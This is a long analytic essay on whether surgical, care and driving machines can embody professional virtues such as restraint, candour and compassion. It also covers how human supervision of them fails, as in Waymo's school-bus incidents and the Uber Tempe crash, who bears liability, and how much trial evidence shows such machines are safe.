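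A Go program can learn from millions of games because each game ends in a win or a loss, but there is no such score for a surgeon's judgement. A panel of surgeons may disagree about whether a colleague should have stopped operating, and the patient's recovery doesn't settle the question, since she may have been lucky.

It is also hard to know what a network has learned. McDowell borrows an example from Wittgenstein in which someone told to keep adding 2 writes the right numbers up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. Nothing in the earlier numbers ruled this out. People seldom surprise one another in this way, partly because they share so many reactions and interests. A network trained on twenty hours of recordings of gallbladder surgery shares very few of these, so a hundred correct responses from it are weaker evidence that the next will be correct than a hundred from a trainee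 surgeon would be.

### Can a machine care if it has nothing at stake?

Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that the problem is more fundamental than the difficulty of finding the right rules. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do all they can, the father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, his organs could save three other people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with professional ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly.

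Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning. Nobody would object if Adam had used an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, because in arithmetic one person's calculation can replace another's. But an ethical dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. Adam will have to live with his choice, and any remorse will be his rather than the app's. Sparrow also argues that good moral advice draws its force from the life of the person who gives it. A machine has no such life, so it could offer at best a "shallow simulacrum" of ethics.

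Carissa Véliz reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that moral agency requires an understanding that comes only from experiencing pleasure and pain, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary. She compares algorithms to moral zombies, which behave exactly like moral agents but would neither celebrate saving a life nor regret taking one.

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies that people usually know what is right but fail to do it because they are weak-willed, impulsive, selfish or inattentive. A machine that could follow its own good advice might do better, and it might detect what matters morally even if it could not feel remorse. She also changes Adam's story so that he turns to the AI because no living person knows him as well. It has observed him for so long that it can predict most of his choices, so turning to it seems much less foolish.

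Her first point is strong for routine work, because a robot has no desire to go home that could tempt it to skip the last safety check. The revised story is less convincing, because even a good prediction of what Adam would do doesn't tell him what he should do. He asked for help because he could not decide, and a record of his past decisions is least useful in that situation.

Sparrow's argument also applies to fewer cases than "machines cannot be moral" suggests. It applies when somebody must decide whether to leave part of a tumour behind to save a singer's voice. The singer is entitled to discuss that with a person who will have to answer for the decision. Keeping a blade five millimetres from an artery is not a personal dilemma, and a patient loses nothing if the machine doing this has no inner life.

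### What the carer may lose

In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that earlier discussions of care robots concentrated on patients and neglected what caring does for carers. People become patient and compassionate partly by looking after someone who needs them, even when they would rather not. If machines take over the demanding and intimate parts of care, fewer people may develop those virtues, and experienced carers may lose them.

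An obvious objection is that care is meant to benefit the patient, not to improve the carer's character. If a robot feeds a patient more comfortably than her son does, it would be odd to have him do it for the sake of his moral development. Hospitals do let trainees practise on patients, but under supervision and because future patients will need skilled surgeons.

A better reply, which Vallor largely accepts, is that care can also wear people down. A nurse with an injured back and eleven people to wash before breakfast is not becoming more compassionate. If a machine does the lifting, she may have the energy to notice that one of them has been crying. Whether this happens depends on what her employer does with the time saved. Vallor's worry comes true if the home dismisses half its nurses when the robots arrive.

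New machines also change what a good carer has to know. In van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection, Mark Coeckelbergh argues that good care depends on practical know-how and that machines may lead carers to work less carefully. Carers will need to learn how to operate a lifting robot while staying attentive to the person in it, because a nurse who watches the control panel throughout the lift may miss the fear on the patient's face.

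### Good machines and good makers

In an essay published by AI4Europe (2021), the philosopher Vincent Müller starts from Aristotle's idea of purpose. The virtues of a good paring knife are sharpness, flexibility and a narrow blade, and a car or a toaster can have virtues in the same sense. The knife has no obligations, and Müller thinks it is confused to suppose that an autonomous car has any.

He illustrates the confusion with a rule that switches on an output when one input is on and another is off. If the inputs mean "human on the road" and "human moving", and the output means "brake", the rule sounds like a duty to avoid a person standing still. But the same rule runs in a toaster, which heats the bread when someone has pressed the button and the sensor has not reached its maximum. The toaster isn't trying to avoid burning the toast. In both cases the obligation rests with the makers,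 who should build machines that contribute to human happiness. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) reports that most critics who have considered the question agree that responsibility for what machines do must always rest with a human being.

In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) divides the work in much the same way. His agents need only behave as an ethical person would. The designers do the moral reasoning, including any thinking about virtue. He defends this modest aim by arguing that society needs well-behaved machines now and that anything more ambitious may be far off.

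Many patients would agree with him. Suppose a join in the bowel leaks in 6% of operations by a devoted surgeon and in 2% of those by a machine. A patient could reasonably choose the machine, since a surgeon's devotion is of little use to her if the join leaks. Most people already trust an aircraft's autopilot without asking whether it cares about them.

Motives still matter to patients for two reasons. First, they help predict conduct in untested situations. A surgeon who cares about the patient will probably try to help in an emergency that no protocol covers, while a machine that matched her in every test may do anything. The argument from reliable conduct therefore holds only for the kinds of situations that were tested. Second, the motive is sometimes part of what a patient wants. A dying man who asks a nurse to sit with him wants her to choose to stay, and a machine that stays by the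 bed because of a timer has not made that choice.

Aimee van Wynsberghe proposes building the values into the design of the whole practice instead of the machine's reasoning. In *Designing Robots for Care* (2013), she adopts four elements of good care from the political theorist Joan Tronto: attentiveness to a need, responsibility for meeting it, competence in doing so, and responsiveness between the carer and the person receiving care. In her method, designers study how people express each element in a particular practice and place, such as lifting patients in a nursing home. They then ask how a proposed robot would affect that practice.

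A robot that lifts a patient by itself and a powered suit that supports the nurse while she lifts both spare the nurse's back. With the suit, she still holds the patient, feels him tense up and can pause or speak to him, so she can stay attentive to him without any software for that purpose. With the robot, designers would have to replace what she notices through her hands, or have her stand close enough to notice it in other ways.

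This is probably the most useful proposal for engineers, because it leads to design choices they can test. It also fits van Wynsberghe's scepticism about moral machines. Formosa and Ryan, who criticise that scepticism, take her work with Scott Robbins to imply that engineers should build only what Moor calls implicit ethical agents, which are machines with safety designed in. But her method depends on having enough carers. A powered suit worn by a carer doesn't help someone who lives alone, or the man who would rather have a machine than a stranger help him undress.

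### Written rules, imitation and mixtures

Engineers who still want some of a professional's judgement inside the machine can write it down, copy it or combine the two.

Written rules, such as the SLEEC rules for care robots, record what people have agreed, and anyone can inspect them. They apply the same way at any hour, but they don't adjust to a particular person. Misselhorn, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, asks how often and how obtrusively a care system should remind someone to drink or take medicine, and how long it should wait before alerting relatives when someone hasn't moved. A written rule sets one value for each, but a good carer would choose different values for a forgetful man who welcomes reminders and a proud one who resents them.

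Designers must also rank the values that an agent's rules serve. Bench-Capon compares two stories in which the options and their consequences are identical. In Aesop's fable, the ant has worked all summer and refuses food to the grasshopper, who played. In a version of a biblical parable, a father who has worked gives food to his son, who hasn't. An agent could follow either story, depending on whether its designer ranked justice or mercy higher, and the requirement that it be "virtuous" doesn't settle which ranking to choose.

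A policy trained to imitate experts can learn skills they cannot put into words, such as how gently to pull on a swollen bowel. But it learns from recordings, which contain only what the instruments and the camera registered. A surgeon who pauses for four seconds before a cut may be checking for a second artery or waiting for a nurse to clear smoke from the view, and the two pauses look the same in the recording. A policy trained on both may learn to wait four seconds and then cut without checking anything.

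More demonstrations wouldn't necessarily help, because they would show more pauses without the reasons for them. Surgeons could supply some of the reasons by explaining their decisions aloud as they work, but they may not be aware of all their reasons, and a surgeon in difficulty needs to concentrate on the operation.

Recordings, like other records of past operations, also leave out the patients whom a surgeon turned away. Suppose she sees 100 patients, operates on 60 and advises the other 40 against surgery. Of the 60, 57 recover well, a success rate of 95%. If only half of the other 40 would have recovered well, operating on all 100 would have had a success rate of 77%. A system trained on the 60 recordings can't learn that the other patients would have done worse, or how she chose whom to operate on. She may have turned one man down because he was out of breath after walking from the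 waiting room, which a surgical camera would not have recorded.

A training set could include those consultations, along with the doctor's notes on why she decided against surgery. That would teach the system what she tended to decide, but not whether she was right, because nobody knows how the 40 would have fared with surgery. The same gap exists within an operation, since a recording does not show the cuts a surgeon considered and rejected.

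Hybrid systems combine rules with learning. Van Rysewyk and Pontier built one called Silicon Coppélia, which combines duties and the calculation of consequences with reasoning from earlier cases. Its choices matched those of medical professionals in six simulated clinical cases. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because six cases can't cover much of medicine and the professionals' own judgement could be wrong.

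A military example may be more useful for surgery. Formosa and Ryan describe Ronald Arkin and colleagues' software for autonomous weapons, which treats the rules of war as constraints. A learning component can tighten the constraints based on the results of an action, but it can't loosen them. Similarly, a surgical robot could widen its margin around an artery from five millimetres to six after a near miss, and only a surgeon could narrow it again.

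The design keeps a rulebook's limits, which people can inspect, and adds some ability to learn from experience. But it doesn't provide practical wisdom, because experience can also show that a rule is too strict. After enough near misses, the safety margin might grow until the robot could no longer reach the tumour. Someone would then have to judge which earlier lessons to discard.

### Restraint as a formula

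Restraint, the readiness to hold back when acting might do harm, looks easier to program than most virtues. Suppose a robot must decide whether to make a cut alone or hand over to a surgeon. Let *p* be the chance that the robot makes a serious error, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of handing over, such as a delay while the surgeon takes the controls. Acting alone has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, so the rule is

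act alone only if *p* × *L* < *c*

If an error would be a thousand times as bad as a handover, so that *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 1, the robot may act alone only when *p* is below 0.001. A programmer can write this rule in a single line. It resembles Aristotle's midpoint, because a limit that is too high makes the robot act rashly and one that is too low makes it call the surgeon unnecessarily.

The formula assumes that the surgeon never makes the error herself. If her own chance of making it is *q*, the expected loss from handing over is *c* + *q* × *L*, and the robot should act alone when *p* is below *q* + *c*/*L*. If she gets this cut wrong twice in a thousand times, the limit rises from 0.001 to 0.003. A robot that ignored her errors would hand over some cuts it was more likely than she was to get right.

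A harder problem is that the robot's estimates of *p* must be well calibrated, meaning that about one in a thousand of the cuts it rates at a one-in-a-thousand risk go wrong. Suppose it estimates 0.0005 for a cut whose true risk is 0.005. It will act alone, although the expected loss is 5, compared with 1 for a handover. Its risk estimate is also most likely to be wrong when it has misinterpreted the situation. The phase predictor in the rabbit study jumped ahead to the cutting phase and stayed there, so it would have been an unreliable guide to whether it was time to cut.

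The value of *L* has to include everything that could be lost. If it covers bleeding and infection but not damage to the nerve that controls the voice, the robot will take risks with a singer's throat that she would never have accepted. If adding her voice raises *L* from 1,000 to 5,000, the limit falls to 0.0002, and a cut with a risk of 0.0005 that the robot could have made alone on another patient now requires a surgeon. Someone has to ask her what she does for a living, or better, what she is most afraid of losing, because the robot can't learn how much her voice matters to her by examining her throat.

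The harm caused by handing over, *c*, depends on whether anyone is ready to take over. With a surgeon at the table, *c* may be 1. If she is in another operating theatre and the patient would bleed while waiting for her, *c* might be 50, which raises the limit from one in a thousand to one in twenty. A hospital that reduced its staff would therefore, perversely, make its robots take greater risks, and the rule would permit each one. A restrained surgeon would have refused to start the operation without someone to help her.

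The rule also covers only one step at a time. Suppose an operation has 200 cuts, each with an independent risk of 0.0009. Every cut passes the test, but the chance of at least one serious error is about 16%, and the total expected loss is 180. If the expected loss from having a surgeon do all the cutting is 50, including her own errors, the robot should have handed over at the beginning. An engineer can correct this by applying the test to the whole plan as well as to each step.

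The formula always results in somebody operating, because it has no term for deciding that nobody should. Restraint required that decision for the 84-year-old man who wanted a summer in his garden.

### From candour to compassion

Other virtues vary in how much of them a programmer can capture. The table starts with the easiest.

| Virtue | What a programmer can specify | How to test it | What remains |
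|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Record every movement and warning, and send the regulator the full record within a day of an injury | Stage an injury and check what arrives | Explaining what matters most to the injured person, and apologising |
| Humility | Hand over when the estimated risk is too high or the image is unfamiliar | Present unusual anatomy and count the handovers | Recognising a kind of problem that nobody thought to test |
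| Courage | Continue when stopping would do more harm | Simulate bleeding halfway through a cut | Overcoming fear, and resisting a manager who wants a shortcut |
| Compassion | Slow down, wait or call someone when a patient seems distressed | Ask patients how it treated them | Understanding her distress and being moved by it |

Candour comes first because much of it consists of passing on information, which machines do well. Cruise had video of its car dragging a woman, and people decided how to present it to officials. If the car had automatically sent the regulator the complete record, with a plain statement that it had moved after the collision, they would have had less room to decide. Designers would still have to choose the report's categories honestly. A form with a box for "side impact" and none for "person under vehicle" could mislead a regulator without containing a false statement.

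A handover rule meant to capture humility is harder to write for moral limits than for technical ones. Sparrow notes that his argument also applies to machines meant to call a human when they meet an ethical dilemma, because a machine must first recognise the dilemma. A surgical robot might correctly report a clear view of the tissue and a low risk of error while removing something the patient had asked to keep.

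Courage changes more when it is programmed into a machine. A robot has no fear to overcome, so its courage consists only of continuing at the right moment. Engineers can test that in a simulator, for example by checking that a robot closes a bleeding vessel before it withdraws. But surgeons also need courage outside the operation, when they admit a mistake or tell the hospital that its schedule is dangerous. A robot can display a warning about the schedule, but it has no job to lose, and the manager can switch the warning off.

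Compassion is last because it depends largely on one person understanding another. Olivieri describes a compassionate doctor as one who grasps that this illness is unique to this patient and in a way suffers with her. The doctor then helps her weigh what medicine can offer against what she values most. A feeding robot can slow down when the woman tires, and she may be grateful, but it has no understanding of what soup means to her because her husband used to make it.

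### Do people accept empathy from a machine?

Some contributors to *Machine Medical Ethics* expected that it would be important for machines to appear compassionate, whether or not they felt any compassion. David Casacuberta and Jordi Vallverdú argue there that empathy is the key emotion in health care, and that medical machines should be able to detect and mimic it. Researchers have since tested how people judge imitated empathy, mostly using written messages.

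Ayers and colleagues compared doctors with ChatGPT in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023). They took 195 questions that verified doctors had answered on a public medical forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals who weren't told who had written each answer preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 45.1% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

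The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They were volunteers answering strangers online, and their answers averaged 52 words, a quarter the length of the chatbot's. The judges were also not the people who had asked for help.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert human responders* (Ovsyannikova et al., 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants, who rated AI-written replies to descriptions of personal experiences as more compassionate than human ones. This held even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders, and also when participants knew which replies came from AI. However, the participants were again judging replies to somebody else.

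When people describe their own troubles, who wrote the reply matters more. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received replies to their own emotional situations. AI had written all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive and felt better after reading them. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. When people wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human over an AI.

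Participants in these studies often admired a machine's compassionate words but valued them less when they needed compassion themselves and knew the words came from a machine. That fits the view that the motive is part of what people want from care. It also tempts companies to pass machines off as people, because those who are deceived may give better ratings. Patient satisfaction is therefore an unreliable measure of compassion unless patients know they are dealing with a machine.

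None of these experiments involved touch. A robot's tone of voice may matter very little to a woman whose arm it is gripping too tightly, and she may judge its kindness mostly by how soon it lets go. Researchers could test this by having a robot lift or feed volunteers at different speeds, with and without sympathetic words, and then asking them how well it had cared for them. Some volunteers would have to be people who can't get up and leave.

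## Does a human supervisor make the machine safe, and who answers for harm?

When engineers can't program a professional's judgement into a machine, they often design it to send questions to a person. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, sent such a question and received the wrong answer.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Texas that stopped for an oncoming school bus. The bus was letting children on, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, and Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. The Waymo car, which was the first vehicle to stop, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still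 out, though there was no crash.

Here the human made the car less safe. The car had already stopped, and staying there would have caused only a short delay. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the car did no worse than most of the drivers around it, but a careful driver would have waited.

A better design would let one assistant make a car more cautious with a single click, but require a second person's agreement to release a car that had stopped for a school bus. A car would occasionally wait several minutes in front of a broken-down bus whose arm had jammed, but that delay is a minor drawback.

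The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't describe what the assistant could see. Without that, nobody can tell whether the assistant was careless or had a poor view.

### A recall that did not end the violations

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses since September 2025, at first for a different reason. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. After a software release that August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. The rule against holding up buses had overridden the much more important rule to stay stopped for a school bus.

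Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and installed new software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 police citations but no collisions linked to the fault.

The violations continued. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that by late January the Austin school district had documented 23 and Atlanta's schools nine. The NTSB looked into another on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

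On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to check whether Waymo's recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. NHTSA is still looking for the causes of the later incidents. At least one involved a person's mistaken answer, which correcting the car's priorities would not necessarily prevent.

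The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company's safety chief says he is confident its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. He also praises the district for reportedly reducing violations by human drivers, which had exceeded 10,000 a year. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so comparing totals can't show which is safer.

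Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what should make a company take its cars off the road when there is proof that they are breaking traffic law. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in them. Violations continued after the update, so Waymo could no longer assume that it had found every cause and had good reason to do one or the other. Keeping the cars off the road for a few hours on school days would have been a small sacrifice.

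### Why people supervise machines badly

A person watching a machine that nearly always works has little to do, and their attention drifts. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, lent volunteers a Volvo for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist steers and keeps a distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports little or no difference at first between assisted and manual driving. After a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning. They were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020).

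Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, ran the same analysis on three small groups totalling 29 people. They again found that drivers had higher odds of being distracted or driving hands-free with Pilot Assist than without it during the second half of the month.

Interviews with Tesla owners suggest that drivers relax most with a system they have come to trust. One user of *Autopilot*, Tesla's standard driver assistance, described going 44 miles without looking up. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* found no such complacency among people using FSD Beta, the company's more ambitious test software. The test software may have made enough mistakes to keep them alert. If so, a machine becomes harder to supervise as it improves, until it no longer needs a supervisor.

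Remote supervisors know only what the car sends them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its assistants don't continuously monitor any vehicle and respond only when a car requests information. In February 2026 about 70 were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Because they wait for a request, they can help only with problems that the car detects. If a car wrongly calculates that it should drive on past a bus, nothing prompts it to request help.

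In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often these staff help the cars, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, so outsiders can't judge how much the cars depend on them. Every company also claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin car did not ignore it.

A slow connection seems unlikely to have given the Austin assistant an outdated picture, a possibility the senator's staff raise, because Waymo puts the typical one-way delay from its American centres at 150 milliseconds and the stop arms stayed out the whole time. Delay matters more when someone drives remotely. Tesla's staff can do this at up to 10 mph, and at that speed a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

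A human supervisor may see a hazard and still fail to prevent a crash. In 2018 Trent Victor, then at Volvo, and colleagues published a test-track experiment in which 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane. Twenty-one people (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it, expecting the car to avoid it. A supervisor therefore needs to know what the machine is about to do as well as what is in front of it.

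A human supervisor also needs time to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 38 metres in that time.

*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes an experiment in which a strong crosswind pushed the car into the oncoming lane. People who were already steering corrected it after 0.69 seconds on average, while those supervising the automation took 1.27 seconds. The supervisors' times also varied more. If their times followed a bell curve, about one in six needed more than 1.9 seconds. Most takeover research reports only averages, as *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points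 out, but slow drivers are the most likely to crash. A fast takeover can also go badly if the driver grabs the wheel before understanding the situation.

A handover protects people only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

### Buying time by stopping

A car can often gain time before harm occurs by stopping. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it stops from 50 km/h in under three seconds, and a remote assistant then has minutes to work out what is wrong. Several of the companies that answered Markey's office therefore design their cars to pull over if the connection fails. The Cruise crash showed that pulling over needs care, but the method is sound on most streets.

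If a surgical robot halts halfway through cutting an artery, the patient keeps bleeding. Suppose the patient loses 300 millilitres a minute and the supervising surgeon takes three minutes to arrive from the next operating theatre. The patient will have lost 900 millilitres by then, nearly a fifth of an average adult's blood. The surgeon therefore has to be at the table, following the operation closely enough to take over at any point. In the rabbit study the surgeon was at the table, because the policy relied on her to identify the current phase. With a better robot the surgeon would have less to do, and the hospital might ask her to watch two operations at once.

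A hospital can test whether its supervising surgeons would respond in time if a robot failed. It could stage failures in a simulator at random moments, without warning, and record how long each surgeon takes to control the bleeding. If ten surgeons in a hundred are too slow, the hospital can't rely on supervision to make the robot safe, even if its written procedures assume it can.

### The moral crumple zone

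The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that human operators can shield a machine and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the blame falls on the nearest person, even if she had little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public blame fell on them. Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, and that they had to take over at the worst moment.

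The idea seems to fit the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

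The NTSB's 2019 findings show how much other people had decided before that night. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and was not designed to allow for pedestrians outside crossings. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency manoeuvres, to reduce false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer drove. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

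Vasquez did bear some of the blame, though. The NTSB found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone and had often looked down. Her defence maintained that she was only listening to the show and had been looking at a work device. The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She therefore had more control than a pure crumple-zone case would require. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

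The criminal blame fell unevenly, which supports Elish. Lapses of attention are predictable when someone watches a car drive itself for hours, and Uber was in a far better position than Vasquez to guard against them. It could have kept the second person or regularly checked the footage from the camera inside the car. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, but only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. The public may also tend to blame the driver. In a 2020 study, Awad and colleagues, from the group behind the Moral Machine, found that people blame the human driver more than the car when both make mistakes.

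The Austin assistant could easily become another crumple zone. "The human said no" is a simple explanation, and it draws attention away from the people who decided that the car could proceed on a yes-or-no answer from someone in another state.

Tom Lawton and colleagues warned in 2024 that clinicians may become "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence. If a doctor makes the final decision on a machine's recommendation, the law may hold her responsible for that decision, even though she can't inspect how the software reached its recommendation. Courts have decided few such cases, so this is mostly a prediction, and some evidence is more reassuring. When Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors, they were more lenient towards a doctor who accepted an AI system's advice to give standard care than towards one who rejected it. But if agreeing with the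 machine is legally safer, a surgeon who has doubts about a cut it recommends has a reason to keep quiet.

### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted more than a person pressing a button on a computer's advice. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

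Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine. A lift with no operator meets both, because it stays put when a child is standing in the doorway and its engineers understand why. The Tempe car had an operator but failed the tracking condition, because its software was not designed for the fact that people cross roads where they shouldn't. In Austin, the reason for stopping was that children might run across the road. The car stopped at first, but a one-word answer then overrode the stop while the stop arms were still in view.

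Tracing is also doubtful in the Austin case. The assistant knew what answer they had given, but may not have known how much the car would rely on it. The engineers knew that, but were not watching the bus. If each person understands only part of the situation, the company can always name someone who was involved, but no one who understood enough to be fairly held responsible for the whole.

Critics object that the conditions are hard to measure. Responsiveness to reasons has no unit, and people disagree about which reasons are relevant, such as whether a passenger's wish to arrive on time should count. A regulator who had to certify "meaningful control" might accept a signed form from a trained supervisor. That would recreate the crumple zone, in which the supervisor takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

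But parts of it are measurable. A tester could stage 200 encounters with stopped school buses, varying the light, the traffic and the remote assistant's answer, and count how often the car remains stopped. For tracing, the tester could freeze a simulated operation at random moments and ask the supervising surgeon what the robot will do next. A surgeon who is right only six times in ten doesn't understand the machine well enough to answer for it. Such tests don't settle which reasons should count, but they would reveal when supervision is only nominal.

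### Who pays, and who is punished

Liability law could shift blame away from human supervisors who had little control over a failure by placing responsibility on those with the most control. As of late 2026, how far it does so depends on the machine and the country.

| | Self-driving car in Great Britain | Defective product in the EU | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The authorised company answers to the regulator; the car's insurer pays the victim first | The manufacturer, including the maker of software | The surgeon, and usually the hospital that employs her |
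| What the injured person must prove | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | A defect, the harm and the link between them | Care below the professional standard, and that it caused the harm |
| The supervisor's position | Not guilty of an offence for how the car drives itself, but must take over when it properly asks | Her mistake does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim | Often the first person the patient sues |

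The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, goes furthest towards protecting the person in the seat. The company that obtains authorisation for a self-driving car is responsible for how it drives, and a car with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys. If the car drives carelessly, the regulator can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, which would matter in a case like Cruise's. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer compensate the victim first, then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to work out whether a sensor, the software or a remote assistant failed.

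The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and manufacturers can be liable for defects in updates they control. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. Proving a defect is difficult with a neural network, so courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume the defect if it refuses. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover indignity alone, so a woman whose feeding robot keeps pressing a spoon against her closed lips, without injuring her, would have to seek compensation under another law.

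Malpractice law depends on carelessness, so it is less suited to a robot that cuts by itself. Suppose the water jet in a prostate operation strays five millimetres beyond the outline, and the surgeon takes two seconds to lift her foot from the pedal. If the outline was wrong, the fault may be hers. If the machine failed to follow it, the patient has a claim against the manufacturer, provided he can get the robot's records. The delay should count against the surgeon only if a competent surgeon would have reacted faster, and the takeover research suggests that many would not.

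A hospital can also be at fault for training its surgeons badly, and a manufacturer for failing to warn the hospital of a robot's risks. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court held that the maker of the da Vinci robot had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it, and that warning the surgeon was not enough. This rule is sensible because the hospital decides who may use the robot.

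But American law could also leave surgeons more exposed as robots become more autonomous. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, blocks most state-law claims that a device was unsafe. Patients can still bring such claims over robots that reached the market through the easier 510(k) route, as most have. If the FDA starts requiring premarket approval for highly autonomous robots, as some expect, an injured patient could lose most claims against the manufacturer and be left to sue the surgeon and the hospital. Congress could prevent that by preserving those claims for robots that make incisions on their own.

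## How much evidence shows that such a machine is safe enough?

Unlike courts and insurers, which deal with harm after it has happened, a regulator or hospital has to decide beforehand whether to let a machine work alone. The decision often rests on a record of trials in which nothing went wrong, and how much that record proves depends mostly on its length.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction *p* of operations, and each operation is independent of the others. The chance that it completes *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

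upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The robot that clipped and cut correctly on eight pig gallbladders has an upper bound of 31% on its failure rate, because a robot that failed almost one time in three would still have a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding all eight times. For the robot that removed the appendix in three rabbits out of four, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

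After *n* operations without a serious injury, the 95% upper confidence bound on the injury rate is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Showing that serious injuries occur in fewer than 0.3% of operations therefore takes about 1,000 operations without one. If one patient is seriously injured, the number rises to about 1,600. In the AquaBeam trial, 116 men had the robotic operation, so a complication that none of them suffered could still affect up to 2.5% of patients.

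These calculations assume that future patients resemble the ones in the trial and that nobody changes the machine. The gallbladder team excluded organs with unusual anatomy, so even the 31% figure applies only to gallbladders with ordinary anatomy.

### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. They concluded that test-driving alone could not prove such cars safe before their release, because the fleets of the time would have needed decades or even centuries to drive enough miles.

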